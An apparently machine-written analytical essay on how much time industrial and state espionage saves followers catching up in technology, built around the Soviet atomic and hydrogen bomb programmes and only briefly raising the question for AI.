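# How much espionage and technology theft have shortened catch-up times, and what that implies for leads in AI

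## Catch-up time and what theft can shorten

A country or firm catches up in a technology when it reaches a point that a leader has already passed. Followers can do this lawfully by reading what the leader publishes, taking apart its products, hiring its former staff and doing their own research. Some also steal, through spies, hacked computers or employees who leave with files. How much time theft saves is an old question in the history of weapons and industry. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because a few companies are ahead and rivals might try to steal their technology.

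Nobody can observe the answer directly. The time a theft saved is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and only what happened leaves records. It helps to fix some terms. The *lag* is the calendar time between the leader's reaching a milestone and the follower's reaching the same one (from the leader's side, it is a *lead*). *Catch-up time* runs from the follower's serious start to that milestone. The *time saved* is then

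time saved = T(without theft) − T(observed)

where both terms are catch-up times and the first is a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened had there been no theft.

A hypothetical case shows how much the result depends on the counterfactual. A leader reaches a milestone in 2000, and a follower starts in 2004 and reaches it in 2010. The lag is ten years and the catch-up time is six. If historians think the follower would have needed seven to ten years unaided, the theft saved one to four years. A three-year disagreement about the counterfactual, which is reasonable for a project of that size, therefore produces a fourfold difference in the estimated time saved. The formula also misses any effect theft has on when the follower starts. If stolen reports persuade a government to begin in 2004 rather than 2006, they shorten the lag by two years but don't change the catch-up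 time.

### Steps and bottlenecks

A catch-up consists of several kinds of work, and what a thief gains depends on which of them the stolen material can replace.

| Step | What stolen material can do |
|---|---|
| Learning that the thing is possible | Almost any evidence will do, including a finished product or a news report |
| Choosing a route | Papers and recruited staff can reveal the leader's dead ends; a finished product reveals only the route that won |
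| Design | Drawings replace much of it; so can a finished product, through *reverse engineering* (working out how a product is made by examining it) |
| Materials | A sample sets the target and papers may give the recipe; the follower still has to produce the material in quantity |
| Plant | Blueprints and equipment lists shorten the planning, but not the building |
| Skilled people | Only recruited staff help, and they must usually train others |
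| Testing | The leader's test records cut the number of trials; the follower must still test its own version |

The easiest knowledge to obtain is that a technology is possible, and obtaining it often requires no theft. In *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, written in the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one secret the United States might have kept about the atomic bomb was that it could be made, and that the country had told everyone. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is already "some fifty per cent of his way" there. That figure is rhetorical, but people who build difficult apparatus report something similar. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, by the sociologist of science Harry Collins (2001), quotes a physicist on the helium–neon laser, which takes so much patience to align that nobody would persist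 without knowing it had worked before: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A follower who learned from a public test or product launch that a technology works would have had that help without theft, so the time it saved should be included in the counterfactual and not credited to theft.

Even a theft that replaces most of a step may shorten a project by much less than the length of that step. In a hypothetical project, design takes four years and building the plant, done at the same time, takes three, so the project takes four years. If stolen drawings cut the design work to one year, the project still takes three years because the plant does.

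T(without theft) = max(4, 3) = 4 years

T(observed) = max(1, 3) = 3 years

time saved = 4 − 3 = 1 year

The theft cut design from four years to one, but it saved only one year overall because the plant, built at the same time, still took three. Design had been the *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary step. Once the drawings arrived, the plant became the bottleneck, and better drawings would have saved no more time. If the plant had needed five years from the outset, the theft would have saved no time at all. If the builders could not have started the plant until the design was complete, the theft would have saved the full three years, cutting the total from seven years (4 + 3) to four (1 + 3). Most real projects probably lie somewhere in between, since builders can start on parts of a plant before the design is final. So an engineer who recalls that the drawings saved his team three years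 of work and a historian who credits them with one year may both be right.

### Skill that documents leave out

Papers also leave out part of what a builder needs. The usual explanation comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may hold a mistaken theory of it. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook cannot use them until he has practised at the bedside. *Tacit knowledge* of this kind is skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot get from documents. Polanyi, who had done industrial research himself, thought that modern industry still relied on it. In a 1958 passage collected in *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026), he finds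 "unspecifiable know-how" in the making of cloth and steel.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, examined how much this matters in practice by studying laboratories that tried to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. The device was small, the equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and of the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they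 gave up when they could not find out why.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or hired someone who knew how to build one. Of the twelve links through which the technique spread, four involved people moving long-term. Visits also often failed at first, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which a receiving laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

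This carries over only partly to stolen papers, because scientists wrote the early articles to claim priority and deliberately withheld details, whereas a spy may get the full workshop file. Collins also did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print, and he noted a later article so complete that it listed manufacturers' part numbers. But the American laboratory that set out to follow that article first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances and changed the electrode material as a result, and a thief cannot consult the authors in this way.

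The sapphire case is more extreme. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, ring for an extraordinarily long time (measured by the "quality factor", or Q). Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement, and none succeeded until June 1999. By then the Scottish group, from Glasgow, had spent a week in Moscow and hosted a Russian colleague for another week, without success either time. They then spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a crystal he had left them, before he checked his notebooks and told them that it was not as good as he had said. They got the result only on his next visit, with another crystal. An editorial in Nature includes a detail that no archive would have held. The Russians' papers mentioned a fatty film on the suspending thread, but Western researchers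 struggled with lubricants for years before they noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

Collins himself says that missing skill accounts for only some of those twenty years. Ties between Russian and Western scientists were also weak, and Western groups suspected that the Russians might have special crystals. But a range from six months to much of two decades supports his more general point that tacit knowledge makes it hard to predict how long copying will take. This applies both to a thief planning a project and to a historian trying to reconstruct one.

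Collins sorts tacit knowledge into five kinds, and espionage is well suited to only one of them, the tricks that an expert knows and withholds. The other four are details that neither side thinks to mention, things one has to see or feel, habits whose importance the expert has not noticed, and abilities that nobody can yet explain, such as speaking grammatically. People pick these up by working together, which is why a recruited engineer can be worth more than the files he brings. Tacit knowledge becomes less of an obstacle over time, as scientists come to understand what they were doing, the skill spreads, and manufacturers build it into equipment that anyone can switch on. Stolen files of the same quality therefore seem likely to help a follower more with a mature technology than with one at the frontier, where the leader is still guessing.

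### Who can use what they steal

Followers also differ in how well they can use outside knowledge, however they get it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability in *Absorptive Capacity*, defining it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Firms that do their own research make better use of other people's research. Hiring is a limited substitute, because much of what a newcomer needs to know, such as how the firm works, what its plant can do and whom to ask, comes only with experience inside the firm. Studies of new technical staff found considerable delays before they fitted in.

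Cohen and Levinthal were writing about lawful learning by firms, so applying their argument to theft is an inference, though a natural one. Wiener had made a similar point about military research, that an enemy cut off from the scientists' informal talk would not have been in a position to evaluate and use their results. The argument makes it harder to estimate how much time theft saves. The followers best able to use stolen plans have strong research of their own, and would also have caught up soonest without the plans. A weak follower that would have needed decades alone has much more time to save, but may be unable to use what it steals. Theft should therefore save the most time for followers in between, which are competent enough to understand the material but still some way from working it out themselves.

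Cohen and Levinthal note that when outside knowledge takes no special expertise to assimilate, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb it. Stolen technology that works unmodified for anyone with the equipment to run it would come close to this limiting case.

### One milestone or a lasting place beside the leader

So far, we have assumed that the leader's technology stays the same. Leaders usually keep improving their technology, and then it matters whether the follower steals it once (*one-off theft*) or keeps stealing it as it improves (*continuing theft*).

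Suppose, in another invented example, that a follower is three years behind and advances at half the leader's pace. It steals everything the leader knows on one day and needs a year to put it to use, which leaves it one year behind. If it then returns to its own pace, the gap grows by half a year every year, and after four more years it is three years behind again. Without the theft, the gap by that date would have been five and a half years. The theft moved the follower forward once but did not change its speed. If the follower could steal continually, with the same year's delay in using what it stole, it would stay one year behind for as long as the access lasted, but it would not get ahead that way.

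Wiener thought that stored information loses value so fast in a changing world that a country's security depends more on the pace of its own research than on secrecy. He also thought that secrecy slowed the leader down. During the war, he recalled, three secret projects each had to discover the use of the same equation because none could learn of the others, which caused a delay of six months to a year and probably more. This is a single recollection about one equation, but it illustrates how secrecy can reduce the lead it is meant to protect.

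Continued theft also poses a risk to the thief. A firm that stops investing in its own expertise in a fast-moving field may become permanently unable to use new knowledge there, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A follower that replaced its own research with espionage could keep reaching milestones while slowly losing the ability to understand what it stole. To keep up, it has to fund both research and espionage.

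### How people estimate the time saved

No one can observe how long catch-up would have taken without the theft, so every estimate relies on a substitute, and the errors tend to be in predictable directions.

Testimony is the most direct evidence of how much time theft saved, but also the most biased. Victims have reason to overstate the saving, since a company may be seeking damages and a government whose rival caught up early would rather blame a spy than admit that the rival was good. Intelligence officers also have reason to overstate it, because a large figure justifies their work. Engineers who used the material have reason to understate it, because any time credited to the spies diminishes their own achievement. They may all be sincere, since officers think of what they delivered and engineers remember their years in the plant. The Soviet atomic bomb is the classic case in which both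 officers and engineers have given accounts. Archives help to check these accounts, but they are more reliable on what material arrived than on how it was used, and officials reporting to their superiors also had figures to defend.

Historians can also compare a programme that had stolen designs with one that did not, but the programmes differ in many other ways, such as money, urgency and industrial base. If the programme with stolen designs also had the bigger budget, the comparison will overstate the effect of the theft. Different starting dates also distort the comparison, because later programmes could draw on more open literature. A statistical study of many thefts is less affected by the oddities of single cases, but spies do not choose targets at random. They may go where the gap is widest, or where their own industry is readiest to use the material, and in both cases some catching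 up would probably have happened anyway. Such studies also tend to measure productivity, which is hard to convert into years.

Evidence on how long lawful imitation takes gives a figure for T(without theft). Managers who answer surveys are likely to think of imitations that succeeded, which would make imitation without theft look faster and the time saved by theft look smaller. In court, the owner of a secret argues that independent development would take a long time, the accused argues that it would be quick, and the judge settles on a number that has to support a remedy. Courts also hear only about thefts that somebody noticed, and a rival who catches up suddenly is easier to notice than one who stole the plans but made no progress.

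## The Soviet atomic bomb: archives and participants on the time saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. It was a copy of the American device, which Soviet agents had described to Moscow while working in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the bomb with British and Canadian help. Few people now dispute that this espionage saved time. Most estimates of the time saved are between one and three years, and they differ mainly because people disagree about what the Soviet programme could have done on its own.

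### From 1939 to the first test

Soviet physicists started from a strong position. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a network of state institutes in Leningrad, Kharkov and elsewhere, one of which had Europe's first cyclotron (a particle accelerator used to study atoms). Several of their staff had trained at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford. After news spread in 1939 that uranium atoms could be split, two Leningrad physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, began calculating the conditions for a chain reaction. They concluded that a bomb would need only kilograms of the right material. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reached a similar answer in Birmingham in 1940, and that both pairs worked from the same published paper by Peierls.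 The German invasion of June 1941 halted the Soviet work when part of it was still unpublished.

The Birmingham calculation led to the MAUD report of July 1941, in which a committee of physicists told the British government that a bomb was feasible within a few years. By October a Soviet agent had got the report to Moscow. The agent was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to an official who saw the British discussions, although Cairncross later denied it. For almost a year nobody in Moscow acted on the report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the material was so good.

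Stalin ordered a modest research project on 28 September 1942, after other intelligence had come in about German work. According to The New York Review of Books, the government consulted several scientists beforehand without telling them about the intelligence. A young physicist, Georgii Flerov, had also written to Stalin that April because he noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, a sign that the work had become secret. Igor Kurchatov, whom the government chose to lead the project, read the MAUD report in October or November. He told his superiors that very good physicists had clearly written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

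The most valuable spies came later. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, a process for separating the explosive form of uranium from the rest. He was at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from August 1944 to June 1946. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on sketches and descriptions of the parts his workshop made. None of the three knew the others were spying.

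The Soviet project stayed small while this material was arriving. Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's top priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity.

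Reed and Kramish, who both had experience of American nuclear weapons work, give the later dates in *Trinity at Dubna* (1996), their report on a reunion of Soviet veterans. The Soviet government decided in April 1946 to build a plutonium complex at Mayak in the Urals. Kurchatov's team achieved its first chain reaction, in a small experimental reactor, on 25 December 1946. The production reactor at Mayak started on 10 June 1948, and the chemical plant beside it received its first used fuel rods that December. By the end of June 1949, the chemists had enough plutonium for one bomb.

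The catch-up time therefore depends on which date counts as the serious start. It was nearly seven years from the order of September 1942 but only four from the decree of August 1945. The Soviet lag behind the United States is easier to measure, and it hardly changed. The Soviet programme achieved its first chain reaction about 49 months after the Americans achieved theirs on 2 December 1942, and it tested its first bomb about 49 months after the first American test. The step from first reactor to first bomb took the Americans 31 months and the Soviets 32, even though the Soviets had a tested design from the outset. The design may still have helped, since a poorer country with its western half in ruins might otherwise have fallen further behind. But the similar times suggest that bomb design was not what limited the Soviet pace in those 32 months.

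### What the stolen material replaced

Espionage first supplied confidence that a bomb was feasible, which Kurchatov got from the MAUD report almost three years before Hiroshima. In practice this saved little time, because the Soviet government did not spend heavily until the bombing had proved to everyone that a bomb was possible.

Guidance on which route to take probably mattered more. In 1943 the intelligence services delivered detailed information on plutonium, an artificial element made in reactors, and plutonium soon became the preferred route. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes Kurchatov telling the official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had allowed his researchers "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Kurchatov's testimony is valuable because he used the material himself and wrote at the time,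 but he was writing to an official about a service that his superiors controlled, and he gave no figure for the time saved.

Fuchs then supplied facts that Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. He also alerted them to a problem with the metal that they had not anticipated. He described the bomb itself too, and Khariton, by then in charge of the Soviet design, received sketches in the summer of 1945. Khariton and Kurchatov were already working on their own design but put it aside because the American one was known to work and Stalin wanted a bomb quickly.

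The Soviets also had to work to use the material. Khariton told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, an interview from about 1993, that the sketches came without all the calculations behind them. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, partly to make sure that the sketches were not disinformation. Beria also suspected that the reports were meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on something with no future. Secrecy kept the material from most of the people who could have used it. Kurchatov could not reveal his source, so he proposed lines of research in seminars as though they were his own ideas, and colleagues worked them out independently. Many admired his intuition, or assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem.

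The Soviet project also seems to have had help from a published source. In August 1945, a few days after Nagasaki, the US War Department released the Smyth Report, an edited account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth that also showed the project's scientists what they could talk about. According to Time's *Science* coverage of the Soviet test in autumn 1949, a foreign reader would have learned from the report that there were two ways to make a bomb, with separated uranium or with plutonium, and that the Americans had succeeded with both. In the magazine's view, Soviet scientists could have told their government the same. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who worked at Mayak, said that both the Smyth Report and American secrets had helped.

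The Smyth Report, an official American publication, came out in August 1945, the month the Soviet crash programme began. Soviet planners could therefore have read about the main routes to a bomb from the programme's first weeks. Only spies could give them the details, such as quantities, dimensions and sketches of the bomb. An estimate that credits espionage with every false lead avoided after August 1945 includes some that the Smyth Report helped the Soviets avoid.

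### Uranium, plutonium and a missed deadline

In 1945 the Soviet Union had about five tonnes of uranium and knew of few ore deposits, but the production reactor at Mayak would need 150 tonnes. Spies could not supply uranium in these quantities. The Manhattan Project had not faced this shortage because it had access to rich ore from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet government put 63,000 people to work on known domestic deposits and sent more than 250 teams across the country to look for others. It learned only in 1946 that the mountains on the southern edge of its zone of Germany held very large deposits. Eastern Europe provided most of the uranium for the early programme.

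Uranium captured in Germany filled part of the gap. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, it had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Reed and Kramish also report a saving of perhaps a year, but they put the find at 45 tonnes of uranium, which is less than a hundred tons of oxide would contain. Both accounts may well go back to the same few people, so their agreement on a year is weaker evidence than it seems. Whatever the exact saving, it came from conquest, helped by good intelligence about where to look, and did not depend on spies at Los Alamos.

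The plutonium plant caused the next delay. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the veterans' reunion that practical know-how was much harder to transfer than scientific results. Soviet intelligence had contacts at the American production sites, but he said it was virtually impossible to steal the details of fuel reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication. According to Sokhina, the chemical process devised by a Leningrad institute fell short of its predicted purification by a factor of more than a thousand, so the chemists had to redevelop it, using university laboratory equipment without shielding. Only 40 per cent of the plutonium metal survived fabrication. Sokhina swept some of the rest from the rafters after explosions, with a dust broom and no mask, and many of her colleagues died in the 1950s.

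Holloway also told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the engineers had to close the first production reactor for a year. That doesn't fit easily with the other dates, since the reactor started in June 1948 and the chemists had enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June 1949. An American chemist who analysed the fallout from the test concluded that the reactor had been running for about a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, or Holloway may have been combining all the troubles of that period.

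Uranium enrichment shows how little good documents can achieve when the difficulty lies in the plant. Fuchs knew the American diffusion process well and passed on extensive written data about it, yet the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In the same years he also gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which they were using by 1949. Holloway thinks that if the plants had produced highly enriched uranium earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a simpler uranium weapon instead of a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

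Kurchatov himself underestimated all this. He already had the American design when he drew up his first timetable, which called for a bomb in 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not keep to those dates, and the test came two years late, though still much earlier than the Americans had expected.

### Putting a figure on the saving

The best-known estimate, and one of the oldest, comes from *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the US Congress published in April 1951. It concluded that Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists from the Canadian part of the project, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned mainly from wasted American effort. The United States had built three uranium separation plants, each using a different process, and only gaseous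 diffusion had proved worth keeping. Because Fuchs knew about diffusion, the Soviets could skip the other two processes. The staff also argued that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951.

Neither argument is very strong. The Americans had built the three plants side by side, so the inferior ones wasted a great deal of money but probably not much time. According to Holloway, the Soviets also pursued every method. The comparison with the American project also assumes that the same things held up both countries, but only the Soviets were desperate for ore. The staff also could not see inside the Soviet programme. They did not know about Hall, and they ranked Pontecorvo as the second most damaging spy while admitting that he might have passed nothing before he fled east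 in 1950. They called 18 months a minimum and gave no upper limit, which was natural for a committee assessing damage.

People still cite the figure anyway. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an official history on a US Department of Energy website, puts the saving at "at least 12-18 months". That estimate relies on a book about the KGB's archive and on Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, so it isn't independent.

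Holloway's own estimate takes more account of the Soviet side. Carnegie Quarterly reports that he thought the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. He argues that Soviet physicists went a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction in 1939–41, and that they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. This supports the view that they could have built an atomic bomb unaided. It is weaker evidence of when they would have done so, because that also depended on how fast miners and chemical engineers could work.

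Khariton gave the largest figure of any participant, telling Higgins that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". He had run the weapons laboratory and knew better than anyone what work the plans had replaced. But he was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and he had seen them from the design side. If he meant how much longer his own laboratory would have needed, some of that time may have overlapped with the wait for plutonium.

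The last figure has the least support. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), Jeremy Stone, the federation's president, wrote that the spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years "according to some estimates", but he did not say whose estimates they were.

### Scientists and intelligence officers

Khariton gave that interview during a public quarrel. Soviet authorities had maintained that the country's scientists received no help from intelligence. When the secrecy ended, former KGB officers claimed much of the credit, and many physicists learned that their leaders had been working from stolen papers. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that spies, not physicists, were responsible for the first bomb. A companion article, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), reports that the two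 men based their case on nuclear research done before 1941. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is neutral and includes material that Barkovsky supplied.

National pride was involved as well as professional pride. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway (1996) thought the larger question was whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or Russia was condemned to a backwardness it could overcome only by stealing or borrowing from the West. That helps explain why some intelligence officials defended the physicists. Barkovsky told the 1996 reunion that espionage had saved time, but that the meeting had disproved the idea that it "had the most important role". Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then second in command of Russian foreign intelligence, made a similar concession in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, saying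 that Soviet scientists could not have understood the stolen information unless they had already been close to the answer.

People on both sides of this quarrel spoke against their own interest, which helps in estimating the time saved. Khariton, the scientist angriest about the spies' boasts, gave the highest figure, two or three years, while Barkovsky, a career intelligence officer, played down his service's role. Khariton's figure therefore deserves more weight than it would if it came from a retired spy. Barkovsky's modesty counts for less, because he was a guest at a celebration of Soviet science and named no figure. The denials of more junior scientists, however sincere, are even weaker evidence, since Kurchatov had made sure they would not know about the espionage.

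The two camps were also partly answering different questions, since Soviet physicists may well have solved the scientific problems and espionage may still have brought the test forward by two years. Mark Kramer, director of Cold War studies at Harvard, leans towards giving espionage more credit. After historians identified another agent, Seborer, he said in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage had helped the scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge". He meant that it had pointed them in the right direction and away from false leads, but like Barkovsky he gave no figure.

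### What Western forecasters expected

Forecasts made before outsiders knew the extent of Soviet spying offer another estimate of when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without it. In March 1946 Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had worked on the American bomb, wrote that any one of several determined nations could duplicate it in about five years, or around early 1951. May's spying was already public by then, but nobody in the West suspected Fuchs.

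Professional intelligence analysts made worse forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces those of the American intelligence office responsible for the question. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and it repeated this estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. British intelligence forecast January 1951.

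| Source | Basis | First Soviet test without spying | Time after August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seitz and Bethe, 1946, in Time | Forecast from experience of the American project | About early 1951 | About 18 months |
| British intelligence, 1948, in Steury | Forecast from uranium supply | By January 1951 | About 16 months |
| US intelligence, 1948–49, in Steury | Forecast from uranium supply and the American timetable | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |
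| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Wasted American effort | Early 1951 or later | At least 18 months |
| Holloway, in Carnegie Quarterly | Pre-war Soviet research | 1951 or 1952 | 16 to 40 months |
| Khariton, in Higgins | Memory | August 1951 to August 1952 | 2 to 3 years |
| Federation of American Scientists | Unnamed estimates | About August 1951 | About 2 years |

Six of the seven rows point to 1951 or include it. It would be easy to take this as confirmation, but a forecast is a poor substitute for a counterfactual:

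forecast date − actual date = time saved by theft + everything else the forecasters got wrong

American intelligence got much else wrong. Its analysts believed, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a large programme. Good evidence to the contrary came in January 1947, when a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside the nuclear industry, and the amount was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts still concluded that the ore for such a programme did not exist, and they did not change their forecast.

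They also based their forecast on how long the American project had taken. Steury points out that this ignored what the Soviets could learn from published information, German scientists and spies, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Of these, only the spying involves theft. An analyst who had believed the Bitterfeld reports could have moved the forecast several years closer to the truth without knowing about Fuchs. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes the failure to organisation, because the Americans had run their wartime intelligence on the German bomb under one general but did not centralise their intelligence on the Soviet bomb in the same way.

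The CIA's estimate of mid-1953 is therefore almost no help in working out how much time espionage saved. The British estimate came closer to the historians' dates, but it also assumed a more severe shortage of ore than the Soviets faced. Seitz and Bethe's estimate is the most useful of the three because they knew the work first-hand, but it was for any determined country and didn't account for the Soviet Union's lack of uranium or the hundreds of thousands of people it would put on the job.

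### Did uranium set the date?

American and British analysts thought the shortage of uranium ore would determine when the Soviets got a bomb, so whatever the Soviets had gained from espionage or German scientists would not get them one sooner. The analysts were wrong about the quantity of ore, but their reasoning holds if uranium was the bottleneck.

The dates support this view up to June 1948. Whatever Khariton's designers knew, the programme could not make plutonium in quantity until the engineers had collected 150 tonnes of uranium and built a reactor. The programme spent the next fourteen months running the reactor, repairing the chemistry and making metal, so ore does not explain that part of the delay. Deliveries of plutonium continued into August 1949, and assembly tests began only on the 18th, eleven days before the explosion. By then the copied design seems to have been ready except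 for its plutonium. If so, more information about the bomb itself could have brought the test forward by a few weeks at most, which would explain why Kurchatov missed his 1947 target even though he already had the design.

How much time the sketches saved then depends on when the Soviet designers would have had their own bomb ready. If they could have managed it by the summer of 1949, the sketches saved no time. They actually tested their own design, which was much smaller than the American bomb and about twice as powerful, on 24 September 1951, 25 months after the copy. Those 25 months could overstate or understate the time saved. The designers had put their own version aside to copy the American one, so without the sketches they might have finished it sooner. But by 1951 they had the experience of a successful test, which they would not have had if they had worked alone. Khariton also suggested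 that plutonium was so scarce between the two tests that the country had no bombs, so the date of the second test may again reflect the supply of material.

The enrichment plants provide a rough check on the time saved, since by 1951 they were producing the material for a simpler uranium bomb. But Soviet engineers had Fuchs's data on diffusion, and without it the material would probably have come later. Stolen information about reactors may also have sped up plutonium production, which would increase the time saved. Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, however, thought that copying was a mistake from the start. He complained to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was "very long and expensive" and said that Soviet scientists should find their own. The 1951 bomb suggests he was right that they could design a better one, but not that they could have had it sooner. A saving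 of one to two years fits this record best. Khariton's estimate of three years would mean that, without the sketches, his laboratory would have taken a year longer to test its own design than it actually did.

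## Other nuclear programmes compared, with and without stolen designs

Every estimate of how much time spies saved the first Soviet bomb depends on a guess about how that programme would have gone without them. Other nuclear programmes offer a comparison because they began with very different amounts of outside knowledge. Some had stolen documents, others had help from an ally or staff who had worked on an earlier bomb, and France seems to have had little of any of these. The closest comparison is the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which involved the same country, weapons institute and main spy as the first bomb, but a stolen design that did not work.

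### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start nuclear fusion, which can make it far more powerful than a fission bomb alone. The physicist Edward Teller had favoured a design called the "Super" since 1942. In April 1946, Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos that reviewed the Super, and he reported on the work to Moscow. German Goncharov, a theorist at the main Soviet weapons institute, later wrote a history of the Soviet project, largely from a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars. According to Holloway's summary of that history, intelligence from the United States first got the Soviets interested in thermonuclear weapons.

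The Super design was unworkable. Calculations at Los Alamos during 1950 showed that nearly every important assumption behind it was wrong (Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*). In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a different, two-stage design, which the United States tested on 1 November 1952.

In May 1952, before that test, Bethe wrote a secret memorandum to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme. He argued that Fuchs could have given the Soviets nothing of much value, because a programme based on his information "must have led to the same failure". He also thought that the Americans had found the two-stage design through a series of accidents, and that more work on the Super would not have led straight to it. Teller replied that the Soviets might well be ahead. He wrote that they could have made a similar discovery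 by modifying the early ideas, and he feared that Fuchs had told them of an idea discussed at Los Alamos in 1946 that was central to the new design. Both men had a stake in the answer, since Teller had been pressing Los Alamos to go faster and Bethe was defending its pace.

Goncharov's account supports Bethe on the main point. Soviet physicists kept trying to make their version of the Super work until early 1954, more than three years after Los Alamos had lost faith in it. But Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the central idea, though Fuchs later denied doing so to the FBI. Soviet physicists did not see what it could do, and neither did Teller or Ulam before about March 1951. The Soviet Union therefore had an essential part of the answer for years without getting a workable design from it. Bethe had also written that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken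 a course like the American one, yet in 1954 Soviet physicists came up with their own equivalent of the Teller–Ulam design.

Hirsch and Mathews, writing before the Soviet archives opened, suspected that Soviet scientists had worked out the secret from the fallout of the 1952 test. Bethe told them he would have expected that to take about three years. However, Goncharov found evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test, and they were still working on the old design more than a year later. The fallout theory fitted the three-year gap well but seems to have been wrong, so the length of a lag is weak evidence of how a follower caught up.

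The Soviets tested their first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, about 37 months after the Americans. That lag was a year shorter than the 49 months for the fission bomb, even though the stolen design was useless for the two-stage bomb. This doesn't show that espionage made no difference to the fission bomb, because by 1952 the Soviet Union had plutonium plants and an experienced design institute, which it had lacked in 1945. It was also working on its own thermonuclear design, Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake", which it tested in August 1953.

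Almost all of the lag built up before the Soviets had the right idea. The Americans took about 20 months to get from the idea to a test, and the Soviets took a little under two years. Better documents might have helped the Soviets a great deal, because they already had the factories and were missing a concept.

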